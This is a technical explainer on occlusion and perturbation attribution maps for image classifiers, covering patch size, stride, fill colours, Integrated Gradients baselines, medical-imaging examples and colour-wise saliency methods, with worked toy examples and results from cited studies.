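For the model x₁ · x₂, with both features equal to 1 and a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2. Occlusion gives 1 and 1, because setting either feature to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0. These values don't depend on how often the two features occur together in the data, so the two methods would still disagree if the features were independent.

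Filling in random values from the data doesn't help either. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1 with equal chance, independently of the other. Hiding x₁ then leaves an average score of 1/2, so the drop is 1/2. With both features hidden, the average score is 1/4. Revealing x₁ therefore adds 1/4 if it comes first and 1/2 if it comes second, and its Shapley value is the average of the two, 3/8.

The rule also fails in the opposite direction. With the model x₁ + x₂ and a zero baseline, both methods give 1 and 1, even if the two features always appear together. They agree because the model has no interaction between the features. If hiding a part changes the output by the same amount whatever else is hidden, measuring that change with one set of hidden parts gives the same result as using all the sets. Independence in the data instead makes two definitions of a missing feature coincide, as Sarpong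 and Commey explain in their discussion of Shapley values. One definition replaces the feature without regard to the visible ones, and the other takes them into account.

I wouldn't take any of this to mean that Shapley values should replace drops.

Each cue has a Shapley value of one half in both toy models, so the value doesn't show whether either cue is enough on its own or both are needed, whereas the drops in score do. Computing the Shapley value also requires scores for pictures with most of their tiles covered, which are unlike anything in the training data.

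### How much real maps change

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured how much common settings change the maps of seven attribution methods, including the sliding patch. They began with a 224-pixel-wide picture of a tennis ball on a blank background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps because enough of the ball always remained visible. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the hot area grew with the patch and became larger than the ball.

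Simple geometry accounts for much of that growth. Along one axis, a 53-pixel patch touches a 19-pixel ball in 71 positions and covers it completely in 35. If the map puts each drop at the centre of its patch, the hot spot will be between 35 and 71 pixels wide.

The way they enlarged the maps probably added to it. They used a stride of 3 and stretched the grid of drops to the full size of the picture. With a 53-pixel patch, the grid has 58 positions a side, which represent 174 pixels at 3 pixels per position, so stretching it to 224 pixels magnifies the map by about 29%. With a 5-pixel patch, the magnification is only about 1%. Placing each drop at the true centre of its patch avoids this magnification.

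They then used 1,735 ImageNet photographs and four networks: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, and a robust version of each, trained to ignore small adversarial changes to the pixels. They compared maps with SSIM, a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images, and computed a localisation error, which is high when a map misses the main object. In the table, the number after ± is the typical spread for one photograph as the patch size changes.

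| Network | SSIM, 29 pixels against 5, 17, 41 and 53 | SSIM, 53 pixels against 52 and 54 | Localisation error, 5 to 53 pixels | Localisation error, 52 to 54 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.34 ± 0.22 | 0.35 ± 0.09 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.42 ± 0.28 | 0.46 ± 0.12 |
| Robust GoogLeNet | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.33 ± 0.17 | 0.35 ± 0.04 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.35 ± 0.21 | 0.37 ± 0.07 |

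Changing the patch by one pixel hardly alters how the map looks, but in the two ordinary networks it changes the localisation error for a typical photograph by about a quarter of the average error. The paper's text gives this figure as about 10%, which doesn't match its table. The error probably changes this much because comparing a map with an object's outline requires a cut-off, and a small change near the cut-off can add or remove a whole region.

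The average error over all photographs is nearly the same in both ranges of patch size, but the spread for each photograph is about two to four times as large in the wide range. A researcher who reports only the average could therefore conclude that patch size hardly matters, even though changing it could produce a very different map for a single photograph.

Robust training made the maps steadier against one-pixel changes but gave no consistent benefit against large ones. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these networks had learned to withstand changes to individual pixels, which helps little when a whole square is covered. The four networks use designs from 2014 and 2015, so the exact figures may not carry over to current classifiers, although the geometry of the tennis ball example still applies.

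Some objects are so large that a square patch of any reasonable size hides too little of them to lower the classifier's score much. For a photograph of a white fence, even the 53-pixel patch produced almost no drop. That patch covers less than 6% of the picture, and the fence looks much the same along its length. Maps change less with patch size when the patch is filled by inpainting, which uses a generative model to supply plausible content.

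### The step

The stride determines whether any patch covers a cue completely. As before, k is the width of the patch and t the stride. Away from the picture's edges, a cue of width c is certain to fall entirely under some patch only if

c ≤ k − t + 1

A 45-pixel patch with a stride of 22, roughly the MATLAB default for a 224-pixel image, will completely cover any cue up to 24 pixels wide in at least one position. With the same patch and the PyTorch tutorial's stride of 9, the limit is 37 pixels. If the stride equals the patch width, as in Xplique's default, the limit is one pixel, and any wider cue may straddle the border between two patches.

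Splitting a cue between two tiles matters most when the network can recognise the cue from either half. If each tile hides half of an eye, for example, both will show only a small drop, and the eye will be missing from the map. Moving the whole grid by half a tile could make it appear. Repeating a coarse map with a shifted grid is therefore a useful check that takes little compute, though it covers only one other alignment.

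### Patches that follow the picture

A square patch ignores object outlines. If it covers part of an ear and part of the lawn, the map assigns the drop in score to both. An alternative is to divide the picture into superpixels, which are small connected regions of similar pixels, and hide those instead. Hiding 50 superpixels one at a time takes only 50 masked runs, and the map follows visible edges.

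The attribution method LIME hides random groups of superpixels in copies of the image. It fits a linear model to the classifier's scores for these copies, giving more weight to those closest to the original, and uses each superpixel's coefficient as its value. A cue that also appears elsewhere in the image may still show an effect, because some copies hide its duplicate.

The random groups also make the maps unstable. When Bansal and colleagues changed only LIME's random seed, the average SSIM between maps was about 0.63 across the four networks, lower than the 0.70 for large changes in the sliding patch. The maps can still look alike at a glance because they share the same segment outlines.

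The number of superpixels also matters, for the same reason as the size of a square. Changing it moved the average result of an accuracy test 130.5 times as much as changing the seed did. This ratio exaggerates the difference, because averaging over 1,735 photographs cancels most of the seed's random effect but not a shift that pushes many photographs in the same direction.

Superpixels differ in size, and a large one tends to produce a larger drop in the score because it hides more. Dividing the drop by the superpixel's area corrects for this but can overcorrect, because the score can only fall so far however much the patch covers. A superpixel's shape can also reveal what it hides. The network may still recognize a dog from a gray region with the dog's exact outline, which it wouldn't from a gray square.

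An algorithm can also find the shape. Meaningful Perturbation, one of the methods in the same study, uses gradient descent to adjust a soft mask over the picture so that it lowers the class score as far as possible while hiding little and keeping smooth edges. The mask needn't be in one piece, so it can handle two distant cues. But the method requires access to the network's gradients, and its result depends on where the search starts. For ResNet-50, maps from different random starts had an average SSIM of 0.72.

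### Several sizes at once

Since the size of the relevant cues isn't known in advance, it makes sense to use more than one patch size, but the results are hard to merge into one map. Suppose a 15-pixel patch lowers the score by 0.05 and a 45-pixel patch over the same spot lowers it by 0.40. The large patch causes eight times the drop but covers nine times the area, so the drops per pixel are about equal. A plain average of the two maps mostly reflects the large patches, while a map of drops per pixel can favour the small ones.

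Keeping the maps separate is more informative because differences between patch sizes reveal interactions between cues. For example, nine 15-pixel squares exactly fill a 45-pixel square. Suppose masking the large square lowers the score by 0.60. If the drops from masking each small square add up to only 0.05, the region contains redundant cues, as in the max model. If they add up to 1.5, the score depends on the cues being present together, as in the min model. The comparison takes ten masked runs per location. It works better with logits or margins than with probabilities, because softmax can make cues appear to interact when their effects on the logits simply add.

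In video, hiding a ball in one frame has little effect if the ball is visible in the next, so the patch has to last for several frames. But a fixed patch soon stops covering a moving object. If a ball 19 pixels wide moves 5 pixels per frame, a fixed 45-pixel square can cover it completely in at most 6 frames of a 16-frame clip.

To keep a moving object covered in a video, the patch has to move with it. Optical flow estimates the direction and distance each pixel moves between frames, and the patch shifts or changes shape to match. Errors in these estimates accumulate from frame to frame, and the patch may drift off the object when something passes in front of it. A moving gray patch also adds its own motion. If the network classifies actions, the patch may hide a ball but still show the path of the throw.

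## When the fill matches what is already in the image

If a black occluding patch slides onto the black side of a killer whale, the picture doesn't change. The classifier receives the same numbers as before and returns the same score, so the occlusion map records a drop of zero. The formula for a masked picture, x′ = x(1 − m) + f·m, makes this exact. Subtracting x from both sides gives

x′ − x = m(f − x)

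The picture changes by the difference between the fill and the original content, and only under the patch. If the two are equal there, x′ equals x, and

s(x) − s(x′) = s(x) − s(x) = 0

When a black patch covers pixels that are already black, the image doesn't change, so the map shows zero there for every classifier. A network that recognised killer whales only by their black sides would get the same zero as a network that ignored those sides. Using logits instead of probabilities doesn't fix this, nor does using a finer stride.

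This failure often leaves a ring on the map. Suppose an evenly black area is 100 pixels wide and the patch is 45 pixels wide. Along that axis, the patch fits inside the area in 56 positions, all of which give a drop of zero. Positions nearer the edge also cover some of the surroundings, so they can produce a drop. If the map averages overlapping patches, only the middle 12 pixels are certain to get a zero. The map then shows low values in the centre and higher values around the border, and a network that actually relies on the object's outline could produce the same pattern.

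The problem mostly does not affect small black details, such as the pupil of an eye, because a patch over the pupil also covers the rest of the eye.

### Near matches

Exact matches are rare in photographs, where even a black coat has highlights and noise. Near matches are common, and they tend to produce drops that are too small. Ancona and colleagues show why by rewriting the drop from setting a single pixel to zero:

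Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∫₀¹ (∂s/∂xᵢ evaluated with pixel i at αxᵢ) dα

The integral is the average gradient of the score as pixel i moves from zero to its actual value while all the other pixels stay put. The formula is the fundamental theorem of calculus: adding up the slope along the way gives the total change. With a fill f in place of zero, it becomes

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − f) · gᵢ

where gᵢ is the average gradient between f and xᵢ. The drop is the pixel's distance from the fill, with its sign, times an average gradient. For a whole patch, one can move all the covered pixels from the fill to their real values together, and the drop is the sum of these products.

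Suppose a logit rises by 0.02 for each unit of brightness in a region, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A black patch then lowers the logit by 4 if the region's brightness is 200, but by only 0.2 if it is 10, although the network is equally sensitive to brightness in both cases.

A near match doesn't always give a small drop, because the average gradient can differ between the two ranges. If a network's output changed sharply between very dark gray and black, gᵢ would be large there and could make up for the short distance. The drop can't exceed the distance times the steepest slope along the way.

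Ancona and colleagues defend multiplying the gradient by the distance with an example about money. Someone's capital in ten years will be 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ is an investment of $100,000 and x₂ an investment of $1,000. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar would add more to the final capital if it went into x₂. But multiplying each gradient by the amount invested shows that x₁ contributes more of the final capital, $105,000 compared with $10,000 from x₂ (the paper prints the second figure as $1,000, but its total of $115,000 needs $10,000). An investment of zero correctly contributes nothing, because zero dollars means no investment.

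A pixel with a value of zero is still present in the image, a point conceded in an appendix to the same paper. Ordinary networks can't take an image with a pixel missing, so the fill has to come from the range of valid pixel values. The network then can't distinguish a placeholder for a missing pixel from a real pixel with the same value.

The appendix still gives a reason to choose zero. If a network has no additive biases and all its activation functions pass through the origin, an all-zero image gives an output of exactly zero for every class. In practice, the output is often close to zero even with biases. Ancona and colleagues call the choice of zero reasonable but arbitrary. Because their reason concerns an all-zero image, it doesn't show that a square of zeros in an otherwise intact photograph is neutral.

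### Four pixels and three fills

A picture with four pixels is enough to see how far the fill can change a map. Let 0 be black and 1 be white, let the picture be (0, 0, 1, 1), and let the classifier's score be

s = x₃ + x₄ − 2x₁ − 2x₂

The score goes up when the right half is white and goes down, twice as fast, when the left half is white. For this picture it is 1 + 1 − 0 − 0 = 2. Covering one pixel at a time gives these drops:

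| Fill | Pixel 1 (black) | Pixel 2 (black) | Pixel 3 (white) | Pixel 4 (white) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| White (1) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mid-gray (0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Painting pixel 1 white, for example, makes the score 1 + 1 − 2 − 0 = 0, a drop of 2. Painting it mid-gray makes the score 1, a drop of 1.

Someone who saw only the black-fill map would conclude that the left half doesn't matter, and someone who saw only the white-fill map would conclude the same about the right half. Interactions between pixels can't explain the disagreement, because the score is a plain sum. Each of the three maps even passes the Sensitivity-n test for every set of pixels, as long as the test uses the same fill as the map. All the drops are correct, but they differ between maps because each drop measures how much it matters to the score that a pixel has its own value rather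 than the fill's.

The gray fill recovers the two-to-one ratio between the weights only because all four pixels are equally far from mid-gray. If pixel 1 were mid-gray, its drop under the gray fill would be zero, even though its weight would still be −2.

### What zero means after scaling

A user can pick one of these fills by accident, because setting a patch to zero makes it black if done before the software normalizes the image and gray if done afterwards. The gray is the mean that the software subtracts from each channel, or about (124, 116, 104) on the 0 to 255 scale with the ImageNet means. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) fill their sliding patch from a zero image, which they describe as gray for this reason.

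With other preprocessing, zero can stand for a different colour. If the software only divides pixel values by 255, zero is still black. If it scales them to between −1 and 1, zero is mid-gray. If it subtracts a mean image, as Zeiler and Fergus did, zero is the average colour of the training photographs at that spot. A zero fill can't test parts of the picture that it matches, such as black fur and night skies when zero is black, or elephants and concrete when it is gray.

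After the rescaling, black is a different number in each channel, so no single value gives exact black in all three. Filling the patch with −2, for example, gives a red of about 7, a green of about 2 and a blue of about −11, and no real photograph has a negative blue. Painting the patch before the rescaling is safer. Either way, a programmer can check the fill by undoing the rescaling on one masked picture and looking at it.

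The scaling also affects how to interpret the experiment in the previous section, where Integrated Gradients marked the empty middle of a handwritten zero as important. Ancona and colleagues scaled those digits so that the background was −1 and the pen stroke was 1. Their fill value of 0 was halfway between the two, so "removing" an empty pixel changed its value. If they had used −1 as the fill, both Integrated Gradients and single-pixel occlusion would have given the empty middle a score of exactly zero.

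### Filling a region with its own average colour

LIME, the superpixel method from the previous section, can replace each superpixel with the average colour of its own pixels, a popular fill that matches the image nearly everywhere. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, tested this fill on a photograph of a husky that a network classified as "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. When they covered every segment except one, the probability fell to 9% with black but only to 77% with each segment's average colour.

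Sokol and Flach attribute the problem to the segmentation, which follows visible edges. Many segments therefore have a fairly even colour, especially in a blurred background, and painting them with their average hardly changes them. Neighbouring segments also get slightly different averages, which preserves the edges between them. The network can still recognise the husky in the resulting simplified picture.

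The distance formula shows a further problem. The differences between a region's pixels and their own average always add up to zero. If the average gradient is the same for every pixel in the region, the drop is

Σ (xᵢ − x̄)·g = g · Σ (xᵢ − x̄) = 0

where x̄ is the region's average. This fill therefore can't detect a network's use of a region's overall colour, such as the red of a stop sign. It can only reveal a dependence on variation within the region. In the four-pixel example, a two-pixel patch over the left half has an average of 0, and one over the right half has an average of 1. Both patches leave the picture unchanged, and the whole map is blank.

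Sokol and Flach tested how general the husky result was with Inception V3 and 100 random photographs from the ImageNet validation set. They divided each photograph into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 segments and covered more and more of them, from none to all, with 20 random selections at each step. They compared eight fills: black, white, red, green, blue, pink, a separate random colour for each segment, and each segment's average colour. For each fill, they computed the mean squared difference between the top class's probability in the original photograph and its probability in the covered one.

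The own-average fill changed the probability less than the other seven fills did, and the gap widened as the segments became smaller. This makes sense because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so a smaller segment is closer to a single colour. The other seven gave similar results to one another at every segment size. Sokol and Flach recommend against the own-average fill.

The second result is an average over 100 photographs and many random selections of segments, so it doesn't show that black, white and red are interchangeable for an occlusion map. A black fill fails on dark regions and a white fill on bright ones, and these failures can balance out in the average while still spoiling individual maps. A fill can also change the probability a lot without hiding content well, because a strange colour can itself disturb the classifier, as the next section explains. This may account for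 some of the fall from 83% to 9% for the husky.

By default, MATLAB instead fills the patch with the average colour of the whole picture. That colour matches only regions close to the average, so the husky result isn't direct evidence against this default.

*Siamese neural networks for continuous disease severity evaluation and change detection* uses the own-average fill on medical images, with a network that takes two images and measures the distance between them. The researchers chose patch sizes by trial, weighing spatial detail against noise, and settled on 8 by 8 pixels for retinal photographs and 32 by 32 for knee X-rays. This fill can erase a spot smaller than the patch by blending it into the surroundings. Small patches are more likely to leave a spot almost unchanged, because a patch inside a much larger spot takes on the spot's own colour.

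### The same zero in Integrated Gradients

Researchers have documented this failure more thoroughly for Integrated Gradients than for sliding patches. Integrated Gradients also multiplies a pixel's distance from the baseline by an average gradient, so a pixel with the baseline's colour gets an attribution of exactly zero. It averages the gradient along a path on which all the pixels change together, but the product is still zero when the distance is zero.

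Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, illustrate this with Inception V4, a convolutional network that correctly classifies their four example photographs with high confidence. With a black baseline, the map for "killer whale" leaves out the black parts of the whale. In the article's interactive figure, readers can choose another baseline colour, and pixels of that colour then lose their importance, even when they belong to the main object.

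They also describe a thought experiment about a medical model that takes blood sugar as one of its inputs and has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A patient arrives with a level of zero, which would be fatal. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives blood sugar no importance in the model's warning, because the patient's value equals the baseline.

The baseline stands for missing information, so the method follows its own definition when it gives no importance to a feature that equals the baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge this. But the definition justifies the result only when the baseline value really means that something is absent, as it does for an investment of zero dollars but not for blood sugar or whales.

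*XRAI* (2019), which introduces a method that sums Integrated Gradients values over image regions, shows an example of this error with a picture of a black beetle. With a black baseline, the map assigns nothing to the centre of the beetle and marks bright pixels in the background instead. Someone looking for evidence that the classifier relies on context could easily mistake this map for it.

*Memory Wrap* (2021) reports the opposite case in images of house numbers, using a white baseline because white is a common background colour in those images. For white digits on a black background, the maps followed the edges of the digits and left out the insides, much like the ring in the sliding-patch example.

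Integrated Gradients gives zero to each matching pixel, even a single dark pixel in a bright area, whereas a sliding patch gives zero only if everything under it matches. Large patches are therefore less affected by scattered dark pixels, but they fail just as badly on dark areas larger than the patch.

### Dark areas in medical images

This problem arises easily in medical images, because many are largely black and a dark area can be the finding itself. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) gives an example, again for Integrated Gradients. A black baseline is common for photographs of the retina, but the paper rejects it for photographs of skin cancer because melanomas are often close to black. The difference between the lesion and the baseline is then almost zero, so Integrated Gradients assigns the lesion almost no importance. The paper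 uses uniform and Gaussian baselines instead. A black occluding patch would have the same problem in the darkest part of a melanoma.

The best evidence for occlusion itself is a correction in *Synthetic Inflammation Imaging with PatchGAN Deep Learning Networks*, which describes networks that predict how an MRI scan made without a contrast agent would look with one. The output is an image, so the researchers measured how much its pixels changed when they set a patch of 32 by 32 input pixels to zero. They averaged the overlapping patches and rescaled the map. They then corrected the map by dividing it by the original scan's pixel values, to bring in information about regions other than the brightest ones.

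By the distance formula, the drop with a fill of zero is the pixel value times the average gradient, so dividing by the pixel value should leave the gradient. For a patch this is only a rough correction, because the change comes from 1,024 pixels at once, while the division uses the value of one. In dark areas, the division also turns small fluctuations into large numbers. Where the scan is exactly zero, the patch changes nothing, so dividing the drop cannot recover the gradient.

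Zero fills are common in other work on scans. *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies* sets cubes of 3 by 3 by 3 voxels (3D pixels) to zero throughout the brain and averages the resulting maps over 100 people. On T1-weighted MRI, a standard type of brain scan, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain are dark, and they grow as brain tissue shrinks. If zero means dark in the scaled scan, a zero cube inside one of these enlarged spaces changes very little, even if the network depends on their size. Averaging over people doesn't help, because everyone's fluid-filled spaces are in roughly the same place.

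*Predicting 2-year time to progression in diffuse large B cell lymphoma* uses zero-filled cubes of 5 by 5 by 5 voxels on whole-body scans that combine PET and CT. PET measures how much of a radioactive tracer each part of the body takes up, so a zero fill makes sense as a way to remove the signal of an active tumour. But the paper interprets a low sensitivity score as a sign that the region contributed little or nothing, which doesn't follow where the tracer was already close to zero. A region without tumour could be evidence of a good prognosis, but a zero fill can't reveal this because it barely changes the PET values there.

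In the CT half of such a scan, the meaning of zero depends on the scaling. On the standard CT scale, water is 0 and air is −1,000, so a zero patch is close to soft tissue and very different from air. After rescaling to the range from 0 to 1, zero usually becomes the darkest value, so the patch is close to air and very different from tissue.

A patch filled with an average brightness can still match other parts of the image. *Deep-Learning-Based Group Pointwise Spatial Mapping of Structure to Function in Glaucoma* describes a network that predicts a patient's sensitivity to light at 52 points of the visual field from a three-dimensional scan of the optic nerve head. The researchers covered small cubes of the scan with its average intensity, assuming that removing information from a relevant region would change the prediction significantly. That assumption is weakest for tissue whose brightness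 is already close to the average.

All these fills have another limitation in medicine. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) argues that zero, blurred and noise baselines are designed only to produce a low class score, which doesn't guarantee a meaningful absence of the disease. A healthy version of the same tissue would be closer to what a doctor means by absence, but it has to be generated. A later section covers generated fills.

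### Using several fills

No solid colour avoids the problem, so one remedy is to repeat the map with a second fill. Black and white make a good pair because no pixel can be close to both. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a pixel with brightness v differs from black by v and from white by 1 − v, and at least one of these is 0.5 or more. Each fill needs its own set of masked runs, so a map with 441 patch positions needs 882 runs with two colours. *XRAI* combines Integrated Gradients maps from a black and a white baseline, and on the beetle the combination picks up both dark and bright pixels.

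How one combines the maps matters a great deal. If the score is linear in the covered pixels, averaging the drops over several fills gives the same result as using the average fill once:

average of (x − f)·g = (x − average of f)·g

The average of a black-fill map and a white-fill map is then identical to a mid-gray map. In the table for the four-pixel picture, for example, the last row is the average of the first two. The averaged map therefore has the same weakness as the mid-gray map. For a mid-gray pixel with a weight of 3, a black fill lowers the score by 1.5 and a white fill raises it by 1.5, so the average drop is zero.

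Averaging the maps from black and white fills helps when the score peaks at a particular shade. If that shade is mid-gray, covering a mid-gray region with either black or white lowers the score, so the average shows a drop, while a gray fill shows no change. Real networks aren't linear, so averaging over black and white isn't generally the same as filling with gray. But the changes can still cancel wherever one colour raises the score and the other lowers it. Keeping the maps separate, or averaging the absolute changes, avoids this.

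Averaging over several fills also changes what the map measures. A map made with a single fill shows how much the score drops when a region is, say, black. An averaged map shows the mean drop over a chosen set of colours, so it depends on which colours are in the set. Suppose a patch over a red sign lowers the probability by 0.4 when it is green, blue, white or black, and by nothing when it is red. The average over the five colours is 0.32. Adding crimson, orange and pink, and assuming that they also leave the probability unchanged, reduces the average to 0.20, although the image and the network are the same.

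Sturmfels and colleagues point out that averaging Integrated Gradients over many baselines replaces the choice of a baseline with the choice of a distribution, and they ask whether this only postpones the problem. One partial answer is to draw the baselines from the network's training images. They found that this version needs more samples before its values settle.

The patch can also be filled with random noise. A noise baseline can match the image by chance at some pixels, and *XRAI* objects that the random distances between baseline and image then produce spurious patterns. This is a serious problem for Integrated Gradients, which gives each pixel its own value, but much less so for a sliding patch. If each channel of each pixel takes a random value from 0 to 255, the chance that a pixel lands within 10 levels of the original in all three channels is at most about 0.055%, so roughly one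 pixel will match in a patch of 45 by 45. Noise therefore avoids accidental matches almost completely, but it introduces a texture that photographs don't contain.

Each pixel can also be filled with the value farthest from its original, black for bright pixels and white for dark ones. No pixel then matches its fill, but Sturmfels and colleagues point out that this baseline contains a lot of information about the picture. A dark bird against a bright sky becomes a white bird against a black sky, with its outline intact. Filling the whole patch with the solid colour farthest from its average would hide the outline. But the fill would then differ from place to place, so if the score drops more in one corner than in another, the reason might be that the first was covered with a black square and the second with a white one.

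*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) defines a suitable baseline as a neutral input on the network's decision boundary, rather than as a particular colour. This gives the sign of an attribution a clear meaning, but a baseline that is neutral as a whole can still match the input's colours in some places.

### A separate map for each colour

Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, turn the dependence on the fill into information. Their method, MC-RISE, extends the random-pattern method RISE and produces a separate map for each colour in a fixed set. They mostly used red, green, blue, white and black. It works as follows:

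1. Make a coarse grid and decide at random whether to cover each cell. In the main experiments the chance was one half.
2. Give each covered cell one of the five colours at random.
3. Enlarge the grid to the size of the picture with soft transitions, shift it by a random amount and blend it with the picture.
4. Run the classifier and record the probability of the chosen class.
5. Repeat this 8,000 times.

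The value for a pixel and a colour is the average probability when that colour covers the pixel, minus the average probability when the pixel is visible. A negative value means that the colour lowers the probability, so the sign is the opposite of that in a map of probability drops. Each run covers about half the picture, so the values describe a region's effect in many partly hidden pictures, whereas a sliding patch measures it in one nearly complete picture.

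Comparing the five colours makes the maps useful. If all five lower the probability at some place, the texture or shape there probably matters more than its colour. If all five values are close to zero, the place is probably irrelevant. If four colours lower the probability and the fifth does nothing, the fifth is probably similar to what is already there. On its own, the fifth map would wrongly suggest that the place is irrelevant, but compared with the other four, it shows which colour the network relies on.

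Hatakeyama and colleagues tested MC-RISE on ImageNet and on a dataset of German traffic signs, where colour carries meaning. They removed pixels in order of importance and measured the area under the class probability curve, so lower numbers are better. For MC-RISE, they removed each pixel by painting it the colour that the method's maps ranked as most harmful.

| Pictures | Network | LIME | RISE | MC-RISE |
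|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | VGG16 | 0.1324 | 0.0664 | 0.0270 |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-50 | 0.1294 | 0.0627 | 0.0204 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.1146 | 0.1046 | 0.0980 |

The area was 59% and 67% smaller than with RISE on the traffic signs, but only 6% smaller on ImageNet. Hatakeyama and colleagues had expected a larger benefit on traffic signs. On ImageNet, the maps for the different colours often looked alike, which the researchers attribute to a greater reliance on texture.

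The test favours MC-RISE, though. LIME and RISE rank places but don't indicate which colour to use, so part of the improvement comes from painting each pixel a colour that lowers the probability more, not from finding better pixels. The numbers show that the colour maps predict which colours will lower the probability, but not how much better MC-RISE locates the important regions.

In one example, the network mistook a "Priority road" sign for a "No vehicles" sign. The maps for "No vehicles" showed that placing any colour except white in the centre would lower the probability of this wrong answer. The maps for "Priority road" showed that placing red there would raise the probability of the right one. Hatakeyama and colleagues suggest that the network failed because the centre lacked red, perhaps due to overexposure.

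The limited choice of colours probably distorts this explanation, because a colour map shows only the effects of the colours tested. The centre of a German priority sign is yellow, which wasn't among the five colours. Red may have helped because it was the closest substitute available to the network. In a further experiment with eight colours, the maps for one sign showed that red, yellow and magenta in its centre would all raise the network's confidence.

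The same idea works with an ordinary sliding patch. Testing five colours at 441 positions takes 2,205 masked runs, well below the 8,000 for MC-RISE. Each value is still the drop in the classifier's score when a small part of the image is covered.

### Marking the places the fill could not test

The cheapest remedy needs no extra runs of the classifier. For each patch position, one can compute how much the fill changed the picture:

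D = (1/n) · Σ |xᵢ − fᵢ|

The sum runs over the n pixel values under the patch. A small D means that the patch barely altered anything. The map can then show that position in a neutral pattern, such as hatching, instead of the colour for zero. D and the drop together distinguish four cases:

| | Small D | Large D |
|---|---|---|
| Drop near zero | The fill didn't test this place | The score barely responded to this replacement |
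| Large drop | The network reacts strongly to a slight change | The score depends on the content, or the fill disturbs the network |

In the four-pixel picture with a black fill, D is 0 for the two pixels on the left and 1 for the two on the right. The map would label the left pixels "not tested" and show a drop of 1 for each right pixel, so it wouldn't suggest that the left half doesn't matter.

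Dividing each drop by D would magnify noise where D is small, as in the MRI maps, so D is better used only as a warning. There is no natural cut-off for a "small" D, because a difference of 10 levels may be invisible noise in a holiday photograph and a visible lesion in a scan. A large D also doesn't guarantee that the fill hid anything. Painting each part of a detailed lawn with its own average green can change many pixel values and still leave something that looks like a lawn.

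The marked positions are also the ones worth rerunning with a second fill. If a black patch leaves 60 of 441 positions untested, covering only those 60 with white takes 60 more runs instead of 441. The new values belong in a separate map or under a separate colour scale, since a drop caused by a white patch isn't comparable with one caused by a black patch.

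## When the patch itself disturbs the classifier

A gray square placed on a lawn can lower the score for "Pomeranian" even if the dog is elsewhere in the picture. The square hides only grass, but it adds four straight edges, four corners and a flat gray surface, which the classifier also processes. A region can look more important than it is if the fill is foreign to the picture, or less important if the fill matches it.

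### Three reasons for a drop

The score can fall because the patch hides evidence for the class (lost evidence), because the patch looks like part of another class (rival evidence), or because the patch makes the whole picture so unlike the training photographs that the network handles it badly (disruption). People usually read an occlusion map as if lost evidence caused every drop in the score.

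In a probability map, the three can look the same. Here is an invented example with three classes:

| | Logit for "dog" | Logit for "cat" | Logit for "maze" | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered picture | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Lost evidence | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Rival evidence | 6 | 2 | 5.3 | 0.66 |
| Disruption | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |

The probability falls by about 0.31 each time, while the logit for "dog" falls by 3, 0 and 2. Rival evidence is the easiest to spot if all the logits were saved, because the logit rises for a class unrelated to the photograph.

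A new top label doesn't by itself show that the patch added evidence for that label. When Zeiler and Fergus covered the Pomeranian's face, the network's top label became "tennis ball", but the photograph did contain a ball. Hiding the face was enough to put that label first, even if its logit didn't change.

A patch can lower the logit of the chosen class by hiding evidence for that class or by disturbing the classifier, so the two effects are hard to tell apart. One check is to place the patch over a region that contains little evidence for the class.

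### Patches that miss the object

Agarwal and Nguyen compared gray and inpainted patches of 53 by 53 pixels on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. When placed outside the box around the object, the gray patch changed the probability of the correct class by 0.09 on average, and the inpainted patch by 0.04.

The difference of 0.05 may reflect lost background evidence as well as disruption, because a gray square beside a cow hides some meadow, while an inpainted square probably replaces it with more meadow. Some of the 0.04 may also come from flaws in the generated content rather than lost evidence. Still, the gray patch had more than twice the effect of the inpainted one, and background clues are unlikely to explain all of that difference.

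In one example, a photograph of a nail, the probability started to fall while the gray patch was still far from the nail, so the map showed a large hot blob around the nail. With inpainting, the probability stayed fairly steady until the patch reached the nail.

Some of the width of such a blob is due to geometry, as the tennis ball example showed. But heat at positions where the patch misses the object entirely must come from the background or the patch itself. Repeating the test at those positions with a different fill can help determine which.

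Agarwal and Nguyen also examined which labels the classifier assigned when gray covered parts of a picture. They used LIME to make 500 copies of each of 200 photographs, graying out a random set of superpixels in each copy. For about 20.5% of these 100,000 pictures, the top label was jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). If the labels were spread evenly across all 1,000 classes, these three would account for 0.3%. When the superpixels were inpainted instead of grayed out, the labels were spread almost evenly.

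The gray pieces seem to add evidence for a rival class, because their winding borders and scattered placement make the photograph resemble a jigsaw puzzle. But LIME covers many places at once, so the 20.5% figure doesn't apply to a single sliding square.

Covering much of an image can also destroy the information that a map needs. A classifier gave one photograph of a freight car a probability of 0.832 for the correct class. A gray square over part of the car lowered this to 0.391, but graying out the background, with the car still visible, lowered it to 0.003. If most masked copies score close to zero whatever they hide, comparing them reveals little about which region matters.

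### Missingness bias

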